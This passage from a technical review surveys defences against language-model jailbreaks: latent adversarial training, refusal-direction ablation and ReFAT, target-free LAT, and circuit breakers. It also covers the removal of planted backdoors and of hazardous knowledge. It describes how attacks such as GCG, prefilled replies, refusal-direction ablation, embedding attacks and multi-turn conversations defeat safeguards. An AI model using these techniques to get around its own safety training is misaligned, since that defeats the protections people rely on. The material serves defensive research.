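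These differences may come from a smaller weight on the adversarial loss rather than from the penalty on the singular values. Fu and Wang reduced that weight from 0.5 for CAT to 0.1 for ER-CAT, which could preserve usefulness without any penalty. When they varied $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 on Vicuna and Qwen2.5, neither robustness nor usefulness changed in a consistent direction. They suggest that the optimiser rescales the gradients, which cancels much of the change in $\beta$. A run with the smaller adversarial weight and $\beta=0$ would separate the two effects, but their published comparison doesn't include one.

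## Training on perturbed hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) works like CAT, except that the attacker shifts hidden activations in one or more layers instead of token embeddings. A hidden activation can reflect the overall request in a prompt, so one shift might have the same effect as many different rewordings. The attacker pushes the model away from the right output in untargeted LAT and towards a particular harmful answer in targeted LAT.

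### Untargeted LAT

Casper and colleagues divide a network at the layer under attack. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x_i$ into hidden activations, and the second part, $g$, turns these into an output. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the right output and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the shift. The attacker only tries to raise the ordinary training loss, so the method needs no example of the failure it is meant to prevent.

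They attacked layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa, a text classifier. They found good layers by comparing results on clean data and under attack. A developer can't make that comparison for failures nobody has foreseen.

The experiments were mainly about backdoors, which are hidden rules, planted during training, that make a network misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in each network and then continued training on clean data with LAT, with attacks on the input (pixels or token embeddings), or with random shifts of the hidden activations. The random shifts are a control that the tests of CAT lacked.

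LAT did best on images, where it gave better combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness than training on pixel attacks or random shifts, both against backdoors and against 18 kinds of attack that were absent from training. Measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs, its improvement was 68% larger than that of pixel attacks, both for the unseen attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch on the image. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features and about 1% in text classification, where LAT didn't always beat random shifts.

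The results on Llama 2 were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight keywords, each followed by a nonsensical sentence, and measured how low a probability the model assigned to these sentences after further training on 10,000 desirable examples. LAT made the model forget the sentences better than embedding attacks did when the examples came from one dataset of conversations, but worse when they came from another, BeaverTails, even though the backdoors were the same. On BeaverTails, LAT was still better at making the model forget ordinary harmful text. Under some settings, all three kinds of training strengthened the backdoors.

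### Aiming the attack at a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a target. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The attacker looks for a shift $\delta$ that minimises

$$-\log p(\tilde y\mid f(x)+\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-p(y\mid f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

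which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The developer then trains the weights on the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde y$ exchanged. The second term approaches zero as the unwanted answer becomes improbable, so the model gains almost nothing by making it even less likely. CAT's away loss has no such floor, which is why Xhonneux and colleagues had to add a threshold.

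Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four roughly evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the shift in each. For jailbreaks, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the settings of a later reimplementation, which attacked the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. The attacker took 16 gradient steps, the length of the shift had to stay below 6.0, and the developer updated the weights four times for each attack.

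The attacker changes activations only at the prompt's token positions. The activations at the answer's positions still hold information about the original prompt, so the allowed perturbations might not be able to produce the states that a jailbreak would.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared plain refusal training on Llama 3 8B with a version that added attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden activations. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT.

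| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in a style similar to the harmful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues nevertheless jailbroke this model by hand.

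The table doesn't show how much of the protection came from the hidden layers, because the last column also includes embedding attacks. On Llama 2, training against embedding attacks without LAT had already reduced the success rate of PAIR to 3.0% and of GCG to 1.9%, which left little room for improvement. Measured success rates also depend on the judge. On the original Llama 2, the last attack in the table succeeded 20.8% of the time under StrongREJECT and 94.9% under the HarmBench classifier, although the training methods ranked similarly under both.

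Training against an attacker with a target made the model much more robust to GCG and prefilled replies than an untargeted version, in which the attacker only tried to prevent a refusal. In most other tests, the untargeted version was about as robust or slightly worse. R2D2 needed about 36 times as many processor-hours as the targeted method.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Backdoors with unknown triggers are a better test than jailbreaks of whether attacks on hidden activations cover more failures than text searches do. A text search can find many jailbreaks too, but it is unlikely to find an unknown trigger. An attack on hidden activations may set off the backdoor's internal mechanism without the trigger. Training that disables this mechanism would then protect against every prompt containing the trigger.

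Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model gave harmful help when a prompt contained its secret keyword. To remove the backdoors, they trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair to the other, with or without LAT at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The training data contained neither the keywords nor the backdoored models' answers to them. The attacker's target was based only on general examples of harmful text.

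A separate model rated the safety of the answers, with higher ratings for safer answers. The table gives the average ratings for four of the models.

| Model | Keyword, before repair | Keyword, DPO | Keyword, DPO with LAT | No keyword, DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -12.9 | -8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | -7.0 | -1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | -4.6 | -4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | -10.1 | -4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

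DPO alone reduced the effect of the backdoor in three of these four models, but all four still had negative ratings. Adding LAT helped far more. In the fifth model, DPO alone left the rating at -12.7, while DPO with LAT and a red team's guesses at the keyword raised it to 2.4. MMLU scores usually fell by less than one percentage point, although one run that used such guesses lost 2.3 points.

These results are the strongest evidence for LAT's wider coverage, because the training corrected behaviour on inputs that no one had supplied. It made the backdoors much weaker but did not remove them, since the keyword still lowered the ratings of all four models in the table, most of all model C's.

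The earlier switch example shows how this can happen. The keyword raises a unit from 0 to 10, the model misbehaves above 5, and the attacker can raise the unit to at most 6. Training could remove the backdoor by teaching the model to ignore the unit, or it could just move the threshold from 5 to 7. Either change defeats every attack within the limit, so the training loss is the same for both. But if only the threshold moves, the keyword still triggers the misbehavior because it raises the unit to 10.

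To prove that a backdoor is gone, a developer would need to know that the perturbed region contains the states the trigger produces, which nobody can check when the trigger is unknown. The developer would also need a sound bound on the model's behaviour across that region, and gradient search doesn't provide one. The researchers could test these repairs only because they knew the keywords, and each test covers a single keyword in a single model. Five keywords in small models are too few to establish Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that latent adversarial training (LAT) solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which backdoors survive safety training. Targeted LAT also requires some idea of the hidden behaviour, since its perturbations are optimised to produce a particular answer.

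### Removing knowledge

A new jailbreak may bring out dangerous knowledge that a model still contains, so unlearning aims to remove that knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues added latent adversarial training (LAT) to several unlearning methods. During training, an attacker shifts the model's hidden activations to make the unwanted text likely again.

One experiment tested ways to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr 7B. The original model answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. A basic method that lowers the probability of the unwanted text reduced the score to 37.4%, and adding latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced it to 26.9%. The model was trained on documents but tested on multiple-choice questions, so the effect carried over to a different kind of task.

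Much of the removed knowledge could still be recovered. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models on only two of the removed examples, for up to 20 steps. The score rose to 63.0% for the model trained without LAT, slightly above the original score, and to 55.4% for the model trained with it. Across all their tests of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in models trained with it.

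LAT also helped a model forget the Harry Potter books. Its familiarity score fell from 0.116 to 0.039 on prompts that included a plot summary, and from 0.038 to 0.012 on Spanish prompts. In another version, the researchers replaced the round perturbation set with one stretched along the directions in which activations vary most. Unlearning was weaker, but the model kept more of its general ability. The researchers also restricted which weights could change, so the shape of the perturbation set may not explain the difference.

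### The refusal direction

The methods above search for the shift. Research on how models represent refusal suggested that a developer might be able to calculate it instead. *Minionese* (2026) reviews this work, which began in 2024 when Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a model's activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones.

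Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, calculate the direction from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions. At each layer, they take the activation at the last token of the user's message and subtract the harmless average from the harmful average:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Let $\hat r$ be the vector of length 1 in the same direction. Ablation, the removal of the direction, replaces an activation $h$ with

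$$h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h)+\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot\bar h_{\text{harmless}})$$

If the component along $\hat r$ averages 8 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones, ablation sets it to 2 for every request and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Yu and colleagues propose that many jailbreaks work by suppressing this component. For each of GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a collection of human-written jailbreaks, they measured how successful prompts moved the activations on average. In three models, the average movement pointed away from refusal much more than expected by chance, except in the earliest layers.

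They then reran the same jailbreaks with the component reset to its average for the plain harmful requests, which stopped nearly all of the attacks. The reset barely changed the models' scores on MMLU and on the MT-Bench conversation test, so they were still answering ordinary questions rather than refusing everything. This is good evidence that the direction matters in these four attacks, but individual jailbreaks could work differently without it showing in the average.

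The evidence that ablation is close to the worst possible attack is weaker. Yu and colleagues compared the refusal directions with 99 random directions of equal length and found that the refusal directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 99 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the most damaging direction. A refusal direction could easily do more damage than all 99 and still be far from the worst.

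### ReFAT: training without the usual refusal signal

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) is a defence based on this finding. In half of the training batches, ReFAT subtracts $r$ from the model's activations on harmful requests, usually in the last three quarters of the layers, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates $r$ every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction changes as the model learns. The attack requires no gradients, so ReFAT uses only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary training.

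The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, averaged over three judges. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released, so its training data was different.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Refusals without attacks | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Targeted LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

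ReFAT defended best against PAIR and ablation, while targeted LAT defended best against GCG. Ablation still worked nearly half the time on the LAT model, so a model can resist many text attacks and still be vulnerable to a simple change in its hidden activations.

Some GCG suffixes defeated ReFAT by getting the model to answer in Italian or in informal English. Yu and colleagues think this happened because they had calculated the refusal direction from standard English instructions, and they recommend using more varied instructions.

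ReFAT helped less when another group repeated it. Yu and colleagues reported that it reduced PAIR's success rate on Mistral 7B from 69.7% to 21.8%. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a fall from 85.5% to 72.3% on the same model, and from 84.2% to 81.1% on Qwen2 7B. They judged success using only the HarmBench classifier, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

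### LAT concentrates the refusal signal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions, although it might be expected to spread refusal over many so that no single change could remove it. They compared the original Llama 2 7B Chat with two versions trained on untargeted attacks, one at layer 4 and one on the embeddings. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they took the difference between the two activations at layer 14. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

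| Model | First direction | Second direction | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% |

The first two directions account for about three quarters of the variation in the LAT model, compared with roughly half in the others. The last column gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused after its own refusal direction was ablated. The model trained on embedding attacks clearly resisted ablation best. The LAT model refused 88 requests and the original refused 106, a difference that could be due to chance.

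The refusal direction from the LAT model was also the most effective for attacking the other two models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT produces a cleaner representation of refusal, which an attacker with access to the weights can locate and remove more precisely. They tested versions of one model against one type of attack, ablation, which can't be done through a chat window. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that training on perturbed activations automatically creates backup mechanisms for refusal.

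### More than one direction

Abbas and colleagues' second direction already suggests that one vector doesn't capture everything. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a search for whole families of refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. Each family is a cone, the set of all mixtures

$$\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are perpendicular to each other and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. Every direction in the cone can control refusal. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested.

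*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction in the hidden activations, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. Adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Removing directions showed that refusal has several components. Adding one direction may therefore be enough to cause a refusal, but removing it leaves other components in place.

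*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a signal for harmfulness from a signal for refusal. On this account, some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This differs from the account of Yu and colleagues, who describe jailbreaks as making a request look harmless.

These findings limit what ReFAT is likely to cover. It trains the model on states in which one direction is weaker. If a jailbreak suppresses another direction in the cone, or several at once, it produces states that the training didn't simulate. The model may refuse in those states too, but only if the training generalises to them.

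### Refusing harmless requests

Yi and colleagues compared several of these methods, including their own, LATPC, on Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the share of 130 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from OR-Bench that each model refused.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Simple adaptive attack | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 62.4% | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Untargeted LAT | 2.5% | 39.0% | 85.5% | 37.2% |
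| Targeted LAT | 0% | 11.3% | 12.9% | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 0% | 23.9% | 88.1% | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 0.6% | 17.0% | 13.8% | 26.2% |

Targeted LAT was the most robust overall and refused the most harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no such refusals, but their harmless requests resembled the harmful ones only in style. Yi and colleagues also found that, before training, the activations for requests that only sounded harmful were close to those for ordinary harmless requests. After training with the refusal direction removed, these activations lay between those for harmless and harmful requests, which may explain the extra refusals.

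The protection from targeted LAT also depended heavily on the set of harmful requests. The simple adaptive attack, which optimises a prompt template by random search, succeeded against the same LAT-trained model on 12.9% of HarmBench requests and 67% of AdvBench requests. Without a defence, it succeeded on 76% of AdvBench requests, so LAT made little difference there.

LATPC modifies ReFAT in two ways. During training, it subtracts only those components of the refusal direction that vary least between pairs of harmful and harmless requests. After training, it adds a correction called post-aware calibration, which adjusts activations while the model is in use. A simple classifier at each layer estimates the probability that a request merely sounds harmful:

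$$P=\mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h+b)$$

If $P$ is above a low threshold $P_0$, the software moves $h$ the shortest distance that lowers $P$ to $P_0$. For example, if $w\cdot h+b=2$, then $P$ is about 0.88. To reach a threshold of 0.01, $w\cdot h+b$ has to fall to about -4.6, so $h$ moves by about 6.6 divided by the length of $w$.

In a separate test on Llama 3, calibration reduced refusals of harmless requests from 52.3% to 36.2%. The main comparison gives 26.2% for what appears to be the same model. If 36.2% is the right figure, the LATPC model refuses more harmless requests than the ReFAT model.

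Calibration could also weaken the defence, because it moves activations towards those of harmless requests, much as Yu and colleagues think jailbreaks do. On Mistral, calibration raised the success rate of the simple adaptive attack from 10.7% to 26.4%. But on Llama 3 the rate fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which this explanation doesn't account for.

### Target-free LAT: many directions at once

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods train on too narrow a range of failures. Targeted LAT always aims at a prepared harmful answer, and ReFAT removes one direction, which usually leads to plain compliance. Real jailbreaks may also get a model to help while it plays a role, writes code or answers in another language. Chen and colleagues therefore search for many different shifts in the hidden activations without specifying any harmful answer.

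The attacker starts with 64 random vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{64}$ of length 1. It multiplies a vector by a fixed strength, adds it to the activation at every token position in layer 10, and records how the activations in layer 20 change. For each vector, it averages this change over eight harmful requests to get a vector $c_k$. The 64 averages form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the attacker adjusts the original vectors to maximise the nuclear norm of $C$, which is the sum of its singular values:

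$$\|C\|_*=\sum_i\sigma_i(C)$$

The nuclear norm rewards large changes that point in different directions. Take two changes of length 3. If they are identical, the singular values are about 4.24 and 0, so the norm is about 4.24. If they are perpendicular, the singular values are 3 and 3, so the norm is 6. But a high norm doesn't guarantee variety, because two identical changes of length 4.5 have a norm of about 6.36.

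A large change in layer 20 also doesn't necessarily produce a harmful answer, so Chen and colleagues checked the model's output. In one run, 17% of the answers were harmful with the random starting vectors, and 67% were harmful after nine steps of the search. Different vectors produced different kinds of answer, including code, role-play and replies in other languages. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the shifts, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the originals.

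The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. The attack columns give the average StrongREJECT score on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. TAP uses another language model to rewrite prompts in a tree search, and CodeChameleon hides the request in an encrypted coding task. The last column shows refusals of harmless requests from OR-Bench.

| Training | GCG | TAP | Other languages | CodeChameleon | Harmless refused |
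|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| ReFAT | 6.2 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
| Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

Older methods defend less well against CodeChameleon. Targeted LAT reduced GCG's score by 86% but CodeChameleon's by only 15%. Target-free LAT reduced CodeChameleon's score by 73%, and it gave similar improvements on Llama 3 8B (from 22.3 to 8.3) and Mistral 7B (from 25.9 to 8.9). However, on Llama 3, an attack that uses a few examples scored higher against target-free LAT (7.5) than against targeted LAT (6.8).

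Refusals of harmless requests increased on all three models. On Llama 3, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 38.4% with targeted LAT, 29.9% with ReFAT and 19.5% with the new method. On Mistral, it was 3.6% with ReFAT and 4.2% with target-free LAT.

To test whether variety explains the gains, Chen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5 without attacks, one with a single targeted direction, one with 512 directions, and one with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The last two were equally robust, and more robust than the first two. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that variety matters more than the number of directions.

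The comparison shows only that 64 well-chosen directions are enough, because it doesn't include 64 similar or randomly chosen ones. A random set of 64 might have worked as well, since in a separate test the benefit of adding directions had largely levelled off by that number. The targeted version had just one direction, so it differed from the others in both the number and variety of directions.

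Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage remains "finite and local". In each round, the model trains on 64 shifts of one fixed length, and each shift is the same at every token position. A real jailbreak can move the activations differently at each position, by amounts that depend on the rest of the prompt. Chen and colleagues expect the states behind jailbreaks to form a curved region that straight shifts can't fully capture, and they propose attacks that adapt the shift to each input.

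## Rerouting the internal states behind harmful answers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced representation rerouting (RR) in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The developer collects harmful answers, records the model's hidden activations as it processes them, and trains the model until those activations point in another direction. They call the resulting models circuit breakers because a model that starts a harmful answer should break off into a refusal or nonsense. RR uses no attacker, whereas CAT and LAT train a model to answer safely while an attacker changes its embeddings or hidden activations.

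### Two datasets and a frozen copy

The harmful dataset contains harmful requests with harmful answers. Zou and colleagues generated them with an uncensored language model and removed any that closely resembled a HarmBench test request. The retain dataset contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Llama 3 already refuses many harmful requests, so a harmful request would put it in a refusing state instead of the harmful state the method is meant to change. For some examples the researchers therefore deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer. With these examples, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. The researchers also added refusals to the retain dataset to preserve the model's refusal behavior. Without these refusals, the success rate was 0.6%, but the model became worse at conversation.

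Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other has adapters, small trainable additions to its weights, in every layer up to layer 20. Both copies process the same text, and the software compares their activations after layers 10 and 20. Let $r$ be an activation in the frozen copy and $r'$ the corresponding one in the trained copy. The loss on a harmful example is

$$L_{\text{harm}}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r\cdot r'}{\|r\|\,\|r'\|}\right)$$

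where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. On a retain example, the loss is the distance between them:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\|r-r'\|_2$$

The developer minimises a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{harm}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10 and training took 150 steps. The weight on moving harmful activations fell from 10 to 7.5 at the halfway point and 5 at the end, while the weight on keeping benign activations in place rose from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Early training therefore mostly moved the harmful activations. A run took 20 minutes on one A100 processor, compared with 128 processor-hours for R2D2.

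### The cosine loss in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the frozen copy produces $(4,3)$ at some point in a harmful answer. The table shows the loss for several activations that the trained copy might produce at the same point.

| Activation in the trained copy | Cosine | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| (8, 6), twice as long | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
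| (-3, 4), at a right angle | 0 | 0 |
| (-4, -3), reversed | -1 | 0 |

The loss does not depend on the activation's length. It falls to zero once the angle reaches 90 degrees, and training then stops increasing the angle. Zou and colleagues also tried steering harmful activations towards random vectors. With one fixed random direction, training on Llama 3 failed to converge. With a new random vector at each step, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

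In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the states at a right angle to the original activation fill 4,095 dimensions, and the cosine loss doesn't determine where among them a harmful activation ends up. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that nothing in the loss keeps the new harmful activations apart from benign ones. The loss also doesn't gather the harmful activations in one place, though doing so would encourage a uniform reply such as a refusal.

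### The claim about coverage

Zou and colleagues argue that to prevent harmful outputs, a developer only has to ensure "coverage of a well defined set of such outputs", not identify every prompt that could elicit them, because the internal representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that elicited it. If every attack that elicits a harmful answer produces similar internal states, then changing those states blocks all such attacks, including prompts that nobody has thought of.

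Rerouting moves the containment problem from prompts to answers. The training answers must span the harmful states, so that a change learned on those answers carries over to every other harmful answer. The model must also be unable to produce harmful answers from any other state.

RR does not check either assumption. The loss is measured only at the tokens of the training examples, so a low loss shows coverage only at the individual states those tokens produce. Coverage of any other state depends on generalisation, as it does with CAT and LAT.

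### The original results

The table gives the attack success rates that Zou and colleagues measured with the HarmBench classifier. The TAP prompts come from attacks on another model. The embedding attack adds optimised vectors to the request, and the direction attack shifts activations in ten layers along directions calculated from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The average also includes human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN.

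| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral with RR | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translated request | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilled reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
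| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Direction attack | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

RR used none of these attacks in training, yet it reduced the success rate of every one. R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, which it used in training, and against translated requests, but much worse against most of the others. The results on prefilled replies fit the idea behind RR especially well, because refusal training often fails once an answer has begun, whereas RR acts on the model's internal states during the answer. When Zou and colleagues prefilled a harmful opening, the activations of the Llama 3 circuit breaker had already shifted away from their original direction before the model began writing. In one test on Mistral, they disguised the key word in the opening, and the activations changed only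 after the model had started writing.

A second experiment supports the view that harmful answers have recognisable states. The researchers used the same two datasets to train a small classifier on the unmodified model's activations, and stopped any answer in which the classifier flagged a token. Over five tests on Llama 3, attacks succeeded on average 6.8% of the time with this classifier and 3.1% with RR. On Mistral the rates were 14.3% and 11.2%. None of the attacks was designed to evade the classifier.

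Circuit breakers made the models only slightly less useful. Scores on the MT-Bench conversation test fell by less than 1%, and refusals of harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. But the released model may not be typical of what the recipe produces. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the released Llama 3 circuit breaker scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, well above the undefended model's 6.44, while a circuit breaker retrained with the official recipe lost 0.18 points. Nobody has explained the gap, and most later attacks on circuit breakers used the released models.

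### Whether harmful answers share their states

Zou and colleagues tested whether protection extends beyond the kinds of harm in the training answers. They divided the answers into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each model was robust to requests from its own category. On Llama 3, protection in other categories depended largely on how close they were to the training category, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities protected other categories better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The choice of training category mattered less on Mistral. So on Llama 3 at least, the training answers don't cover harmful states that are far from them.

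RR can miss even answers similar to those it targets. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, used RR against a backdoor that makes a model say it hates the user. When they read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes still expressed this sentiment in a garbled sentence. Automated scoring had missed these sentences, so RR had seemed to disrupt the backdoor.

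Simko and colleagues measured the carry-over directly. They took 159 HarmBench requests with harmful answers, changed the capital letters at random, and translated the text into five languages. For each request, they compared how far RR moved the activations of the original and of the altered versions, and recorded the smallest movement. On average, it was 0.49 times the original's by cosine distance and 0.63 times by ordinary distance, where 1 would mean full carry-over. The ratios show that RR's effect on the activations weakens when only the form of the text changes, though they don't show that the altered versions defeat the defence.

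The claim that harm can't come from other states has held up less well. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took five harmful answers they had obtained from the Llama 3 circuit breaker through Crescendo conversations. They trained a classifier to distinguish the model's layer-20 activations on the harmful dataset from those on the retain dataset, and it was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then gave the model the same harmful answers with different preceding text. The activations moved towards the harmful group when the answers followed a direct request, but most fell in the benign group when the answers followed the full conversation.

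The answer was worded identically in both cases, so the internal state behind an answer depends on the text that led to it. This contradicts the premise that the representation is independent of the attack. It is also expected, because attention lets earlier text affect the state at each later token.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) note in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that five hand-made conversations with one model are a small sample. They compared three multi-turn attack methods on three models without circuit breakers, and calculated for each method the direction that separates harmful from harmless conversations. The directions had only low to moderate cosine similarity, although the attacks were similarly successful. But harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on, which doesn't suggest that the harm becomes invisible inside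 the model. Husieva and Alvarez measured activations at the end of the attacker's message, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues measured them in the answer, so both findings could be correct.

### Stronger embedding attacks

Zou and colleagues presented their embedding attack as a stand-in for the worst an attacker could do. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted the attack's low success rates because attacks on continuous inputs with no size limit had succeeded every time in other fields. They repeated the attack on the released models with three changes.

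They replaced the optimiser, which was very sensitive to its step size, with one that uses only the sign of each gradient component. They also started the search from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction instead of a repeated letter. With the old starting point, models produced the agreeing opening and then kept repeating the letter. They had the model write an answer after every five steps of the search, up to 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if the HarmBench classifier labelled any of them harmful.

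| Embedding attack | Mistral with RR | Llama 3 with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The rise to more than 50% took no extra computation and no tuning, so the original figures largely reflected a weak search.

The rise to 100% is harder to interpret because the attacker has 20 chances. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful 88% of the time. Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers would flag at least one of 20 harmless answers 64% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which Schwinn co-wrote, shows this effect in one comparison, where an attack that generates a great many answers had the highest success rate according to an automated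 judge but the lowest after correction with human labels.

Schwinn and Geisler checked the classifier's labels by reading 40 of the answers. Of the 20 it had flagged as harmful, one was harmless, but other answers to the same request were harmful. Of the 20 it had passed as harmless, three were harmful. They concluded that the 100% figure was probably not an overestimate.

A separate test by Simko and colleagues suggests that RR still reduces the quality of the answers an attacker gets. They attacked the Llama 3 circuit breaker on 41 requests with six settings of an embedding attack and kept the most harmful answer to each request. The attack succeeded on 90.2% of requests by the HarmBench classifier but only 29.3% by StrongREJECT, compared with 100% and 90.2% on the undefended model. Simko and colleagues think that the HarmBench classifier's verdict often depends on the first few words,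 even if the rest is incoherent. Choosing among six attempts also raised the HarmBench figure considerably, since no single setting succeeded on more than 54% of requests by that classifier.

Schwinn and Geisler note that their attack also succeeded on every request against Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and an earlier Mistral 7B, so the weakness isn't specific to circuit breakers. They add that embedding attacks mainly threaten models whose weights are public. Their result refutes the claim that RR blocks every route to a harmful answer, but it doesn't establish how many of the open routes text prompts can reach, though multi-turn conversations show that they can reach some.

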